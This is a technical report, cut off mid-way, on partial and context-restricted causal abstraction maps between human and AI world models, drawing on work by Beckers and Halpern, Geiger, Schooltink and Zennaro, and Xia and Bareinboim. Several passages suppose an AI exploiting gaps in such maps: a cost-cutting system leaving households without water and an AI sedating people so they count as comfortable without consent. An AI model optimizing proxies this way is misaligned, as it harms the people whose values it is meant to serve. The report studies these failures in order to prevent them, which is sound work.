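# Partial and context-restricted correspondences between human and AI world models

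## What a partial map between two world models is

A world model is the set of variables an agent uses to describe the world, with their causal relations and probabilities. A person's world model contains variables such as "the tap is running" or "the patient is in pain", and people state what they value in terms like these. An AI system that learns its own world model may use different variables. Getting such a system to act on human values therefore requires a map between the two sets of variables. That map may cover only some human concepts, or hold only in ordinary conditions.

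AI safety researchers call the general difficulty the ontology identification problem, where an ontology is the set of categories a system uses to represent the world. Pärnpuu's (2016) philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, credits the first definition to a 2011 paper by Peter de Blanc. De Blanc considers an agent whose programmers defined its utility function (the rule that scores outcomes) over the objects in its initial ontology. If the agent replaces that ontology, it cannot score anything until it translates the function into the new one. Pärnpuu compares this with a devout Christian who takes her goals from the Bible and then loses her faith. She may keep helping the poor for new reasons, but going to church every Sunday is presumably harder to carry over.

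The mathematics for stating exactly when a translation between models works comes from research on causal models. Most of the people who developed it were studying other things, such as gas molecules and temperature, neurons and brain regions, or voters and voting blocs. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the subject of this report. Its detailed model is a neural network, and its coarse model is an algorithm over concepts that people can understand. Using the coarse model to represent a person's picture of the world, and the detailed one to represent an AI's, extends the paper's setting.

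### Causal models and interventions

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, divide the variables of a structural causal model into exogenous ones, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous ones, each with a structural equation that gives its value in terms of the other variables. They add a set of allowed interventions, which are the changes that someone can make or cares about.

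A small waterworks will serve as the example throughout. Two pumps deliver X1 and X2 units of water, each 0, 1 or 2. The second pump's pipe has a valve S, which is open (S = 0) or shut (S = 1). The flow that reaches households is

Y = X1 + (1 − S)·X2

Each pump has three settings and the valve has two, so the system has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 states. We treat this system as the AI's model, the low-level model L.

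An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant. The intervention S ← 1 fixes the valve shut regardless of what normally determines its position, and leaves the equation for Y unchanged. This differs from observing that the valve is shut. If the operator always shuts the valve when pump 2 is idle, a shut valve is a sign that the pump is idle, but forcing the valve shut does not stop the pump.

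The set of allowed interventions determines what a simplified model must get right. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gives the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. The experimenter cannot reach the switch but can take bulbs out, so the allowed interventions are to do nothing, remove either bulb, or remove both. Turning a bulb on is not an allowed intervention, so a simplified model of the room need not get its effects right.

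### The abstraction condition

The person in the example does not think about pumps. Her model, the high-level model H, has one variable of its own, supply W, and the equation Y = W, which means that what comes out of the taps is what the works supplies.

Connecting the models takes a function τ from low-level states to high-level states, and a function ω from low-level interventions to high-level ones. For models without chance in them, Beckers and Halpern require

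τ(L(u, i)) = H(τ′(u), ω(i))

for every outside condition u and every allowed intervention i. Here L(u, i) is the state in which the low-level model ends up when the outside conditions are u and someone makes intervention i, and τ′ translates the outside conditions. In plain words, there are two routes from a low-level situation to a high-level result. One can intervene below and translate the outcome, or translate the situation and make the matching intervention above. The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the low-level one if both routes always end in the same place. Rubenstein and colleagues had earlier stated the condition for models with probabilities, where the two routes must yield the same distribution over high-level outcomes.

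Their example of a failure is total cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease. Their diet trials contradicted each other because total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount, one through LDL and the other through HDL, and the high-level model predicts the same effect for both. If every diet in those trials had changed only LDL, the total would have worked well enough.

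Beckers and Halpern derive ω from τ instead of choosing it separately, because they think a free choice of ω lets quite different models count as abstractions of each other. Roughly, a low-level intervention translates to "set W to 3" if the low-level states compatible with it translate to exactly the high-level states in which W is 3. If those low-level states translate to all the high-level states, the intervention translates to doing nothing. If neither condition holds, it has no translation.

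Beckers and Halpern illustrate the rule with a falling object. The low-level variables are velocity v, height h and mass m, and the high-level ones are kinetic energy, ½mv², and potential energy, 9.81mh. Setting the mass alone leaves every pair of energies possible, since v and h can still vary, so the rule translates it to doing nothing at the high level. But for an object with a given velocity and height, a new mass changes both energies, so the condition fails. Beckers and Halpern fix this by disallowing interventions on mass alone and keeping those that set velocity, height and mass together, without changing the variables or the formula for translating them. They call the result a "sensible and useful" abstraction.

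Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, find no consensus on which of several closely related definitions suits which situation, though all the definitions require the two routes to agree.

### Local maps and where they hold

A local map is a translation from low-level states to some human variables, with a limited claim attached. It has four parts:

- the covered variables, which are the human variables to which it assigns values;
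- a set of low-level states in which its maker claims that it holds;
- a set of interventions under which its maker claims that it goes on holding;
- the translation function τ.

The map needs no separate entry for ω if ω follows from τ as above. Its region of validity is the set of states and interventions for which the abstraction condition holds. This region is a fact about the two models, so the region someone claims for the map can be larger or smaller than the actual one. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes structural properties, which determine what kinds of mapping are permissible, from consistency properties, which determine whether reasoning with either model leads to causally consistent results.

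Two simple maps cover the variable W in the waterworks. Map A adds the pumps:

W = X1 + X2

It overstates the flow by S·X2, so it is right when the valve is open or pump 2 is off. That is 9 states with the valve open and 3 more with the valve shut and pump 2 idle, 12 of the 18. Map B counts only the first pump:

W = X1

It understates the flow by (1 − S)·X2, so it is right when the valve is shut or pump 2 is off, which is again true of 12 of the 18 states. At least one of the two maps covers each state, and both cover the 6 states with pump 2 off, which makes it possible to consider joining A and B later.

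If the main bursts, neither map holds. The equation for Y assumed an intact pipe, so both maps still turn pump settings into a household supply even though the water is running into the street. (With both pumps off they give zero, which is correct by accident.) Deciding what "supply" should mean to the person in such a case requires extending her concept, a problem AI safety writers call model splintering.

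The formula X1 + X2 doesn't show where it stops being true. With X1 = 1 and X2 = 2, map A returns 3 whether the valve is open or shut, but when the valve is shut the flow is 1. A map can therefore be defined at a state and still be wrong there, and the literature on causal abstraction mostly formalises where a map is defined. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) describes the correspondence between levels as a "partial translation map" from the outset. Geiger and colleagues let both τ and ω be partial functions, which need not have a value for every input, and send any state without a translation to a special symbol, ⊥. Beckers and Halpern had required a total function for each high-level variable.

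This kind of gap arises naturally in neural networks. Geiger and colleagues work through a network that compares pairs of shapes, with each shape encoded as two numbers, such as 0.012 and −0.301. There are three shapes, so the translation from number pairs to shapes is defined at only three points of the plane. For the network's inner layers, they define the translation only at activations that some input produces.

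They also offer a graded version of the condition, for maps that are nearly right. It requires choosing a measure of how far apart the two routes end, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average. Their example is a coarse adding machine that rounds whole numbers down to multiples of ten before summing them, and its average error is 4.5. The two routes agree when the last digits of the two numbers add to less than ten, which happens for 55 of the 100 pairs of last digits, and they differ by 10 for the other 45. For someone relying on the machine, the rule about last digits is more useful than the average.

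### Partial in variables, in context, in range

A map may cover only some of the human variables. Schooltink and Zennaro (2026), in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, build a theory for this case by dropping the usual requirement that every high-level variable have a low-level counterpart. Their example is an ecosystem with four high-level variables: humans, predators, deer and squirrels. One detailed study covers hunters, deer, squirrels and berry bushes, but not predators. Another covers eagles, wolves, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels, but not hunters. Each maps into part of the overall model. In the waterworks, if a person also cared whether the water was safe to drink, neither map A nor map B would give that variable a value, since no combination of two pumps and a valve corresponds to it.

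Gaps in the opposite direction are common, since most low-level variables have no human counterpart. Geiger and colleagues put these variables in a cell of "forgotten" variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a thirteen-variable model in which a whole row has no high-level counterpart. These gaps cause problems only when a forgotten variable affects what the person cares about, as the valve in map A does.

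A map may also hold only in a certain context, meaning a fixed setting of one or more variables. (Beckers and Halpern use the word more narrowly, for a setting of all the exogenous variables.) For example, household flow may depend on pump 2 only when the valve is open. Statisticians call this context-specific independence, and looking for it is one way to find such contexts. Beckers and Halpern give a simple example with three on-off switches in the lower-level model and two in the higher-level model. Each higher-level switch is on if its own lower-level switch or a shared third one is on. The abstraction fails in general, but it holds if every allowed intervention keeps the shared switch off.

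*Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, Wentworth's commentary on Beckers and Halpern, describes a deeper form of the same thing. In a box of colliding billiard balls, which ball affects which depends on where the balls are, so the values of the variables determine the structure of the causal graph. Wentworth first offered the step from billiard balls to a fluid as an abstraction that a fixed grouping of variables would miss. He later concluded that this example does not meet Beckers and Halpern's definition and replaced it, but his point about the causal graph does not depend on it.

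Pärnpuu usefully separates problems of context from problems of level of detail. Replacing atoms with subatomic particles makes a description finer. But the same pointing finger, described at the same level of detail, can be neutral in one culture and an insult in another, and a finer description of the hand would not resolve the difference.

Lastly, a map may hold only over a limited range of states. The formula 9.81mh for potential energy is accurate near the ground, but it gradually becomes less accurate with height and is too high at the altitude of a satellite. Research on neural networks has found similar limits. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) looked for the largest subset of test examples on which a logical model of a reasoning task was an abstraction of the language model BERT, and limited its later analysis to the subset where this relation held. *Combining Causal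 Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) divides the inputs among several candidate models. It assigns each model only inputs on which that model meets a minimum standard of faithfulness, and assigns the remaining inputs to a trivial model.

The boundary between context and range is not always sharp. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, GPT-2 small, to compute the truth value of "(o1 and o2) or o3". When they swapped the contents of one internal location between two inputs, the model behaved as if that location held the answer in only about 78% of tests. The successes were mostly on inputs where "o1 and o2" was false. On those inputs the formula reduces to o3, so an internal state that tracks only o3 matches the answer. Map B similarly ignores a term and is right whenever that term is zero. Being able to state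 the condition "o1 and o2 is false" matters more than whether one calls it a context or a range of inputs.

The remedy depends on how the map is limited. If the map leaves out a variable, one needs another map or has to accept that the AI's model is no help with that concept. If it holds only in some contexts, one has to check whether the current context is one of them. If it holds only within a range, one has to measure some quantity and compare it with a threshold, and setting the threshold is often the hard part.

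### Right at a state, wrong after a change

So far, the counts for maps A and B are of states in which the supply the map gives equals the flow (12 of the 18). This is weaker than satisfying the abstraction condition, which also covers what happens when someone changes something.

With X1 = 1, X2 = 2 and the valve open, the flow is 3, and map A gives 3. Shutting the valve reduces the real flow to 1. But under Beckers and Halpern's rule this translates to doing nothing, because the valve is not in the formula for W, so the high-level model still has a flow of 3. Shutting the valve plays the same role for map A as changing the mass did for the energies. Map B correctly gives 1 with the valve shut and the pumps unchanged, but opening the valve raises the flow to 3 without changing W. Starting a pump can also make map B wrong. If the valve is open and pump 2 is off, the map is right until pump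 2 starts.

How many states survive depends on which interventions the map has to withstand. In the table, a state counts only if the map is right there and stays right after every change listed in the row. (The rule gives "set pump 1 to 2" no translation on its own under map A, since W still depends on pump 2, but at a known state one can write it as setting both pumps, the second to the value it already has.)

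| Changes the map must withstand | States for map A | States for map B |
|---|---|---|
| None, or pump 1 only | 12 (valve open or pump 2 off) | 12 (valve shut or pump 2 off) |
| Both pumps | 9 (valve open) | 9 (valve shut) |
| Pump 1 and the valve | 6 (pump 2 off) | 6 (pump 2 off) |
| Any single change to a pump or the valve | 3 (valve open, pump 2 off) | 3 (valve shut, pump 2 off) |
| Any combination of changes | 0 | 0 |

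A system that only reads gauges and reports the supply needs the top row. A system that runs the pumps and the valve needs the bottom row, where neither map has any region left. So the same translation is a good map for one system and useless for another that can do more. Geiger and colleagues build this into their definition with the symbol ⊥. If an allowed intervention leads to a state without a translation, the two routes do not match, so a valid map must have a set of states that its allowed interventions cannot leave.

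A partial map can fit records of past behaviour and still fail under intervention. Suppose the operator has a standing rule never to shut the valve while pump 2 runs. Every state in the logbook then has the valve open or pump 2 off, and map A fits the logbook perfectly until someone breaks the rule. Schooltink and Zennaro formalize this distinction by measuring a map's error separately for observing a value and for intervening to set it. Each error is the largest distance between the results of the two routes, over all choices of covered variables. Under the operator's rule, map A has zero observational error but a positive interventional error. Beckers and Halpern raise a related objection to the condition of Rubenstein and colleagues. With a convenient probability distribution over outside conditions, two unrelated models can each count as an exact transformation of the other, so Beckers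 and Halpern require the condition to hold for every distribution on the low-level model.

This standard is arguably too strict for temperature as people use it, but that objection is weaker for an AI that searches over its own actions for the ones that score best. A reader's comment on Wentworth's post argues that nobody needs the concept of temperature to behave well when someone freezes half a room and burns the other half so that the average stays the same. Such interventions are improbable, and an average weighted by probability would rightly give them little weight. An AI's search, however, can turn up the very interventions that nobody thought likely. In the waterworks, a system with the goal of raising W under map A gains just as much from running pump 2 against a shut valve as from running it with the valve open.

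## Choosing which human concepts to map and averaging out the rest

Anyone who maps an AI's model to a person's has to choose which human concepts to cover and how to handle the remaining variables on both sides. Ignoring a low-level variable, such as the valve in the waterworks, can make the map wrong about the concepts it covers.

A map that leaves out a human variable, such as whether the water is safe to drink, may still be right about everything it covers. The omission causes a problem only when someone uses the map to judge how good a state is and the answer depends on the missing variable.

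The usual way to handle an omitted variable is to marginalize it, which means removing it from the model by averaging over its values. If the valve is open two days in three, independently of the pumps, the average flow is X1 + ⅔·X2, and a model without the valve can use that formula. Whether the formula keeps working depends on what people or an AI do to the valve.

### What removing a variable does to a causal graph

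A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation uses it. Schooltink and Zennaro (2024), in *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions*, give rules for removing a variable from such a graph. In their medical example, smoking and air pollution both leave tar in the lungs, and tar causes both lung cancer and shortness of breath. Nobody can measure the tar, so the modeller wants a graph of the other four variables.

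An older method, the cluster graph, puts every low-level variable into a group and treats each group as one high-level variable, so tar has to share a group with one of the other four variables. If it goes with smoking, setting the combined variable also sets tar, so the model can no longer vary smoking and air pollution independently. If it goes with lung cancer, the graph gains an arrow from that group to shortness of breath, which wrongly suggests that one disease causes the other.

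The partial cluster graph, which Schooltink and Zennaro introduce, lets the modeller drop tar and adds arrows to make up for it:

- Where a directed path ran through the dropped variable, a direct arrow takes its place. Smoking and air pollution each get an arrow to lung cancer and another to shortness of breath.
- Where the dropped variable was a common cause of two remaining variables, a two-headed arrow joins them. It stands for confounding, meaning that the two vary together because of a hidden common cause.

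Leaving tar out of the graph requires both kinds of arrow. Two people who smoke equally and breathe the same air can still carry different amounts of tar, and the one with more is more likely to have both conditions. Without the two-headed arrow, the graph would imply that the conditions are independent among people with the same smoking habits and air.

Schooltink and Zennaro prove that, for any graph built this way, some high-level model matches the results of all interventions on the remaining variables. So dropping a low-level variable need not make the model less accurate about the others, as long as nobody intervenes on the dropped variable. If doctors learned to wash tar out of the lungs, the direct arrow from smoking to cancer would overstate the risk for the patients they treated. Map A goes wrong for a similar reason when someone shuts the valve.

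### Causal embeddings

In a partial cluster graph, every high-level variable still has a low-level counterpart. So it does in constructive abstraction, the strongest of Beckers and Halpern's definitions, which Lorenz and Tull consider particularly useful for AI models. The causal embeddings in Schooltink and Zennaro's 2026 paper drop this demand. An embedding has four parts:

- a set R of low-level variables that the map uses;
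- a set S of high-level variables that it covers;
- an assignment of each variable in R to a variable in S, which leaves none of S without a counterpart;
- for each variable in S, a function that turns the values of its counterparts into a value of its own.

If S contains all the high-level variables, this is an ordinary abstraction. The graphs must also match. Once everything outside R is removed from the low-level graph and everything outside S from the high-level graph, two variables in S must have an arrow between them exactly when some of their counterparts in R do. The same applies to two-headed arrows.

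In the same paper's ecosystem example, the first study's map into the overall model has both kinds of omission because it ignores the berry bushes and maps nothing to predators. In Schooltink and Zennaro's simulation equations, berries feed both deer and squirrels, so removing the berries leaves a two-headed arrow between the two animals. Predators affect both animals in the overall model, so removing predators leaves the same arrow. The graphs therefore match and the map counts as an embedding, although the hidden cause is food in the first study's model and wolves and eagles in the overall model.

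To check the numbers as well as the arrows, one needs the embedding error:

error = max over X′, Y′ ⊆ S of D( P_H(Y′ | do(τ(x))), τ[P_L(Y | do(x))] )

Here X′ and Y′ are sets of covered variables, X and Y are their low-level counterparts, x is a setting of X, and D is a distance between probability distributions. The intervention do(x) sets X to x, and the two distributions result from the two routes in the abstraction condition. Replacing do(x) with an observation of x gives the observational version. An error of zero means the embedding is consistent.

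X′ and Y′ come only from S, so this error doesn't measure changes in uncovered variables. For example, a map into the forest model that doesn't cover wolves could have zero error even if the AI wiped them out.

Schooltink and Zennaro also prove that if the graphs match, some choice of high-level equations and value functions brings the interventional error to zero. This helps a scientist who is still free to write the high-level model, but it helps less when that model is a person's existing picture of the world, because its equations are already fixed.

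The reverse does not hold, since a map can be right about every intervention and still fail the condition on graphs. In an example from the 2024 paper, Y = X·Z, where X is 1 or 2 and Z is always odd, and the high-level model records only whether Y is even. Multiplying by an odd number does not change whether a number is even, so the high-level model loses nothing by omitting the arrow from Z to Y. Rejecting every map with a missing arrow would rule this one out unnecessarily.

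### When one human value stands for several low-level ones

Merging values loses information differently from dropping variables. The map from the second ecosystem study adds eagles and wolves into a single count of predators, and red deer and fallow deer into a single count of deer. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call the requirement for merging values safely the abstract invariance condition. If τ translates two low-level values, v1 and v2, to the same high-level value, then under the same outside conditions the low-level equations must turn both into downstream results that τ also translates alike.

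Total cholesterol fails this condition, and so does the count of predators under Schooltink and Zennaro's simulated equations, which they chose to give reasonable-looking numbers without using real data. In these equations, each fallow deer lowers the squirrel count by 0.5. An extra eagle eats 5 squirrels and 2 fallow deer, so the net effect is 4 fewer squirrels. An extra wolf eats one fallow deer and no squirrels, which adds 0.5 squirrels. "One more predator" therefore has no definite effect on squirrels. Schooltink and Zennaro treat a consistent high-level model with these counts as straightforward to define, but no such model can be exact for their simulated forest.

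Xia and Bareinboim note that the condition is hard to verify, because the true low-level model is rarely available, and that compressing data breaks the condition whenever the lost detail affects later variables. They therefore keep the merged variable and change what it means to intervene on it. Setting a high-level variable to a value now means choosing at random among the low-level settings that translate to that value, each with the probability it would have had anyway, given the variable's direct causes.

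Their example has two insurance companies and three plans. Plans 1 and 3 lead to an approved claim 90% of the time, and plan 2 only 10% of the time. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap, so a data scientist merges them. The more reputable company sells plan 1 to 40% of its customers and plan 2 to 10%, and the other company has these shares reversed. (Both sell plan 3 to the other half.) "Give this customer a cheap plan" is then ambiguous. At the reputable company, four cheap plans in five are plan 1, so the chance of approval is

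0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

At the other company it is 0.26. The companies are equally common in the model, so the overall figure is 0.5. (The paper gives 0.596, which weights the companies 0.7 and 0.3 and does not fit its own model.)

In the original graph, the company affects approval only through the plan. After the merger, two customers with "a cheap plan" have different chances of approval depending on which company sold it, because the company is a clue to which cheap plan it was. So the high-level graph needs a new arrow from company to approval. In general, when merging the values of X loses information that matters, each cause of X gets an arrow to each effect of X, and a two-headed arrow joins any two effects of X. Hidden common causes of X and another variable require more two-headed arrows. Xia and Bareinboim call the resulting model a projected abstraction and prove that it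 gives the correct answer to every high-level question if interventions follow their averaging rule.

They also tested whether the extra arrows matter in practice, using coloured pictures of handwritten digits. The high-level model reduced each picture to light or dark, and the task was to estimate how that shade affected a label for the picture's colour. A neural network that used the ordinary cluster graph never learned the right answer, however many samples it had. A network with the extra arrows got closer as the samples increased, and it had a lower error than a network trained on the full pictures.

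The averaging rule is the weak point of a map that an AI will act on. It assumes that whoever carries out "give a cheap plan" picks between plans 1 and 2 at the old rates. Xia and Bareinboim note that other rules are possible, and an AI trained to save the insurer money would choose by its own rule. If it picks plan 2 every time, approval falls to 0.1. In the waterworks, map A gives W = 2 for the pump settings (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). With the valve shut, these produce flows of 2, 1 and 0. Weighting them equally gives an average flow of 1, but if pump 2 is cheaper to run, a cost-cutting system will choose (0, 2) and households will get no water.

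### Filling in a variable that has no counterpart

One can also try to estimate an uncovered human variable from the covered ones. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf, 2024) defines maps from a smaller model into a larger one that do this. The map draws the values of the larger model's additional variables from their probability distribution given the variables that both models share.

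One of their examples starts from a model of X and Y alone. The larger model adds a hidden common cause H and an intermediate variable M:

X = H + noise, M = X + noise, Y = M + H + noise

Their map meets the consistency requirement for interventions, but that requirement covers only X and Y, so the values the map fills in for H can be wrong as soon as someone intervenes. Suppose H and the three noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If someone forces X to 2, H still averages 0, because X has no effect on H. But the values the map fills in for H average 0.8, because the filling rule is based on the original data, where a high X was evidence of a high H.

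Buchholz and colleagues also prove that if the additional variables form a system unconnected to the first, the filled-in values remain correct under interventions on the first system. So an estimate of an uncovered variable is only as good as the assumption that interventions don't change its relation to the covered variables.

Filling in a missing variable and then merging it with another can also fail to give a valid causal transformation, even when each step is valid on its own. Suppose a town gets water from the mains, X1, and from private wells, X2, and total use is Y = X1 + X2 + noise. The AI's model has only X1 and Y, while the person's concept is total supply, X1 + X2. In a version of this example with independent noise of equal size, Buchholz and colleagues show that estimating X2 and adding it to X1 gives a total centred on (X1 + Y)/2. The estimated supply therefore depends on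 water use, which is an effect of supply. If someone restricted water use, the estimated supply would fall even though the wells were still full.

### Averaging over something people value

None of these papers deals with human values, but their rules extend to values if the person's model includes a utility variable U, with an arrow into it from everything the person cares about. The danger is easiest to see when the person cares about only two variables.

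Let C = 1 if a person is comfortable with what is happening to them, and K = 1 if they have consented to it. The person values comfort only together with consent, so U = C × K. Consent also makes comfort more likely:

P(K=1) = 0.5, P(C=1 | K=1) = 0.9, P(C=1 | K=0) = 0.1

The AI's model has a variable that matches comfort but none that matches consent. The obvious way to transfer the person's values is to assign each level of comfort its average utility in past records. In those records, half of all people are comfortable (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) and 45% are both comfortable and consenting, so 90% of comfortable people have consented. The transferred utility is 0.9 for comfort (C = 1) and 0 for discomfort (C = 0).

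Now the AI makes everyone comfortable. This replaces whatever used to determine comfort, so consent no longer influences it, and comfort is no longer evidence of consent. Half the people have consented, as before, and expected utility is 0.5, not 0.9.

Checking the map would not reveal the embedding error, because the map covers only C and is exactly right about C, whether someone observes comfort or forces it. But the error can change the AI's decision. Before the AI acts, expected utility is 0.45. According to the transferred utility, forcing comfort raises this by 0.45, but the true increase is only 0.05. If a way of forcing comfort also lowers utility by between 0.05 and 0.45 through its other effects, the AI will judge it an improvement even though it leaves people worse off on average.

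Consent is a common cause of comfort and utility here, so dropping it leaves a two-headed arrow between them. If the omitted variable were an effect of comfort, the average would survive. Let R stand for whether the person sleeps well, let U = C × R, and suppose that comfort causes good sleep, with

P(C=1) = 0.5, P(R=1 | C=1) = 0.9, P(R=1 | C=0) = 0.1

Forcing comfort now gives an expected utility of 0.9, the same as observing it, because the AI's action also improves sleep. Dropping R leaves only a direct arrow from comfort to utility. But the records are identical in the two cases, with 45% of people having both comfort and the omitted condition, 45% having neither, and 5% having each one alone. More past data on C and the omitted variable cannot distinguish the two cases without some knowledge of which variable causes the other.

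Observing a digit and setting it also give different results in Xia and Bareinboim's second experiment. In its pictures, zeros were usually red and fives usually cyan. Pictures that happen to show a zero are therefore usually red, but setting the digit to zero produces zeros of every colour.

Even 0.5 is optimistic for the consent example, because it assumes that the AI's way of producing comfort doesn't affect consent. An AI might instead sedate people before they can agree to anything. They would count as comfortable, but none would have consented, so expected utility would be 0. As with the cheap insurance plans, the concept groups together cases that differ in a way that affects utility, since "comfortable" covers both people at ease and people under sedation, who can't consent.

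We don't always need to find consent itself in the AI's model. Suppose the model has a variable for the answer A that people give when asked, and consent affects comfort only through A. Among people who gave the same answer, comfort is then independent of consent. So the average utility of comfortable people who said yes remains correct when the AI makes others who said yes comfortable. Mapping A serves the same purpose as adjusting for the company in the insurance example. If the model has no such variable and we don't know how consent responds to the AI's actions, the transferred value of comfort is a range instead of a number.

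### When a human variable may be left out

A human variable V may be left out if, once the covered variables are fixed, utility doesn't depend on it. If utility does depend on V, one may average over it only if

P(V = v | c, do(i)) = P(V = v | c)

for every intervention i that the AI can make and every covered state c that could result. The probability on the right is the one used for the average. Strictly, only the expected utility at each c has to stay the same, so a change in V that happens to cancel out does no harm. Few people choosing variables will be able to count on that.

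The table applies the rule to an AI that can force a covered variable C.

| Relation of V to C | Does the average survive forcing C? |
|---|---|
| V has no connection to C | Yes, if the AI's method doesn't affect V directly |
| V is an effect of C (sleep) | Yes, if the method leaves the link from C to V intact and affects V in no other way |
| V is a cause of C (consent) | No, unless a covered variable such as A accounts for the connection |
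| V and C share a hidden cause | No, with the same exception |

One can therefore choose what to map by listing the variables that utility depends on, then the interventions available to the AI, and giving priority to the variables in the last two rows. These priorities can change when the AI gains a new ability. For example, sleep was safe to leave out until the AI could administer a drug that makes people comfortable and keeps them awake.

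If nobody knows which row applies, a small trial can help. The AI acts on a sample of people, and someone measures V without using the AI's model. For consent, they would ask people whom the AI has made comfortable whether they had agreed to it. About nine in ten would say yes if the average were still valid, but only half would with the numbers above.

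## Using context-specific independence to find where a map is valid

Choosing what to map doesn't determine where each map holds. One way to find out is to look for context-specific independence. For example, map B (W = X1) works when the valve is shut because the flow is then independent of pump 2. Statisticians have tools for reading such independences off a causal graph, and with one further step we can use the same tools to find regions where a local map is valid.

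### Independence in one context

Ordinary conditional independence covers every value of the variable one conditions on. X and Y are independent given Z if

P(X | Z, Y) = P(X | Z)

for all values of Z, so anyone who already knows Z learns nothing about X from Y. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (1996), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, define a version that fixes some variables C at particular values c. X and Y are contextually independent given Z and the context c if

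P(X | Z, c, Y) = P(X | Z, c)

for every combination of Y and Z that can occur in that context. Under other values of C, X and Y may depend on each other.

Pensar, Nyman and colleagues (2013), in *Labeled Directed Acyclic Graphs*, borrow an example from earlier work. A guard notes the gender of each person who approaches a building and whether they wear a badge. Spies always wear one, visitors never do, and female workers wear them more often than male workers. So gender helps predict the badge for workers, but not for spies or visitors. An ordinary graph of these variables needs 11 probabilities, and a model that uses gender to predict the badge only for workers needs 9.

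In the waterworks, Y = X1 when the valve is shut, so Y is independent of X2 given X1. When the valve is open, Y = X1 + X2 and the independence fails. Conditioning on X1 matters if the pumps share a power supply. A power cut stops both pumps, so even when the valve is shut, an idle pump 2 is a sign that pump 1 is idle and the flow is zero.

### How a context deletes arrows

The causal graph of the waterworks has three arrows into Y, from X1, X2 and S, and they look the same whatever the valve is doing. Pensar and colleagues add labels to such graphs. The label on an arrow lists the settings of the other direct causes under which the arrow makes no difference:

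- X2 → Y has the label S = 1, because a shut valve cuts off pump 2.
- S → Y has the label X2 = 0, because the valve doesn't matter when the pump behind it is off.
- X1 → Y has no label, because pump 1 always matters.

The graph for a context omits each arrow whose label covers every state that the context allows. Boutilier and colleagues call these arrows vacuous.

The labels also show which states are interchangeable. For each setting of pump 1, the first label groups the three states with the valve shut, and the second adds the state with the valve open and pump 2 off. That puts 12 of the 18 states into three groups of four. These are the 12 states in which map B is right, grouped by the value it gives them. The other 6 states stay separate.

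We can also use the reduced graph to check whether two variables that no arrow joins directly are independent, given a set of variables whose values we know. The standard test is d-separation, in which we check every path between the two variables. A known variable blocks a path if it is a link in a chain or a common cause. A variable where two arrows meet blocks the path unless we know its value or the value of one of its effects. If every path is blocked, the two variables are independent. Boutilier and colleagues apply this test to the reduced graph and include the context among the known variables. If X1 and X2 share a power supply and the valve is shut, one path still runs from X2 back to the power supply and then through X1 to Y, and knowing X1 blocks it.

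Boutilier and colleagues prove that every independence this test finds is real, but the test can miss some. Suppose X affects M only when Z = 0, and M affects Y only when Z = 1. Then X never affects Y, but the full graph still has a path between them. The test finds this independence only when run separately for each value of Z, an approach Pensar and colleagues call reasoning by cases. Tikka, Hyttinen and Karvanen (2020) note in *Identifying Causal Effects via Context-specific Independence Relations* that a complete check is coNP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large graph.

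### From a vanished arrow to a local map

None of these papers is about translating between two models, which also requires the abstract invariance condition from the previous section. Under that condition, a map may merge low-level values only if everything downstream responds to them alike. Restricting the condition to one context connects it to the arrows that vanish in that context. The derivation below combines the two ideas and does not come from any of these papers.

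1. Suppose the arrow from X2 to Y is vacuous in context c. Then, for any setting of Y's other direct causes, Y has the same distribution whatever the value of X2.
2. If no hidden variable influences both Y and one of its direct causes, Y's distribution also stays the same when someone sets those causes instead of observing them.
3. A map that ignores X2 merges settings that differ only in X2. By step 2, Y responds to all of them alike, so intervening and then translating gives the same distribution as translating and then intervening, provided the intervention leaves c in place.

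The map must pass this check for every variable it covers. The person in the waterworks may also care about the electricity bill, which depends on X1 + X2. Shutting the valve removes the arrow from pump 2 to the flow but not the arrow from pump 2 to the bill. Map B still gives the right supply, but a map that covers both the supply and the bill must keep track of pump 2.

Independence compares probabilities, whereas Beckers and Halpern's condition compares outcomes case by case. Suppose a lamp lights when a switch is up and a hidden fair coin shows heads, or when the switch is down and the coin shows tails. The lamp has a one-half probability of being lit whether the switch is up or down, so a map that ignores the switch gets the probabilities right. But flipping the switch always changes whether the lamp is lit, and an AI that can see the coin could use the switch to control the lamp.

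Map A is valid when the valve is open, even though no arrow vanishes. The flow then depends only on the sum of the pump settings, and the nine combinations of settings give only five different sums. Pensar and colleagues distinguish groupings that follow from context-specific independence from arbitrary ones, and grouping the combinations by their sum is arbitrary in this sense. A search for vanishing arrows would therefore find map B but miss map A. Finding both also requires checking which of the remaining settings have the same effect.

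A drug trial in Xia and Bareinboim's *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) shows how much context can matter. Patients can take two doses, which the high-level model merges into a single variable for whether they got "full treatment". The model also leaves out wealth. In the data, 85% of patients who took both doses recovered, but if everyone were given both doses, only 50% would recover. Xia and Bareinboim conclude that the high-level model is right about observations and wrong about interventions.

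The equations also contain a context-specific independence, because poor patients recover 10% of the time whatever they take. Rich patients recover 90% of the time with both doses and 10% otherwise. So "full treatment" is a correct merger within each group, but the two groups need different high-level equations. The 85% recovery rate arose because 94% of those who took both doses were rich.

### When the missing variable stops mattering

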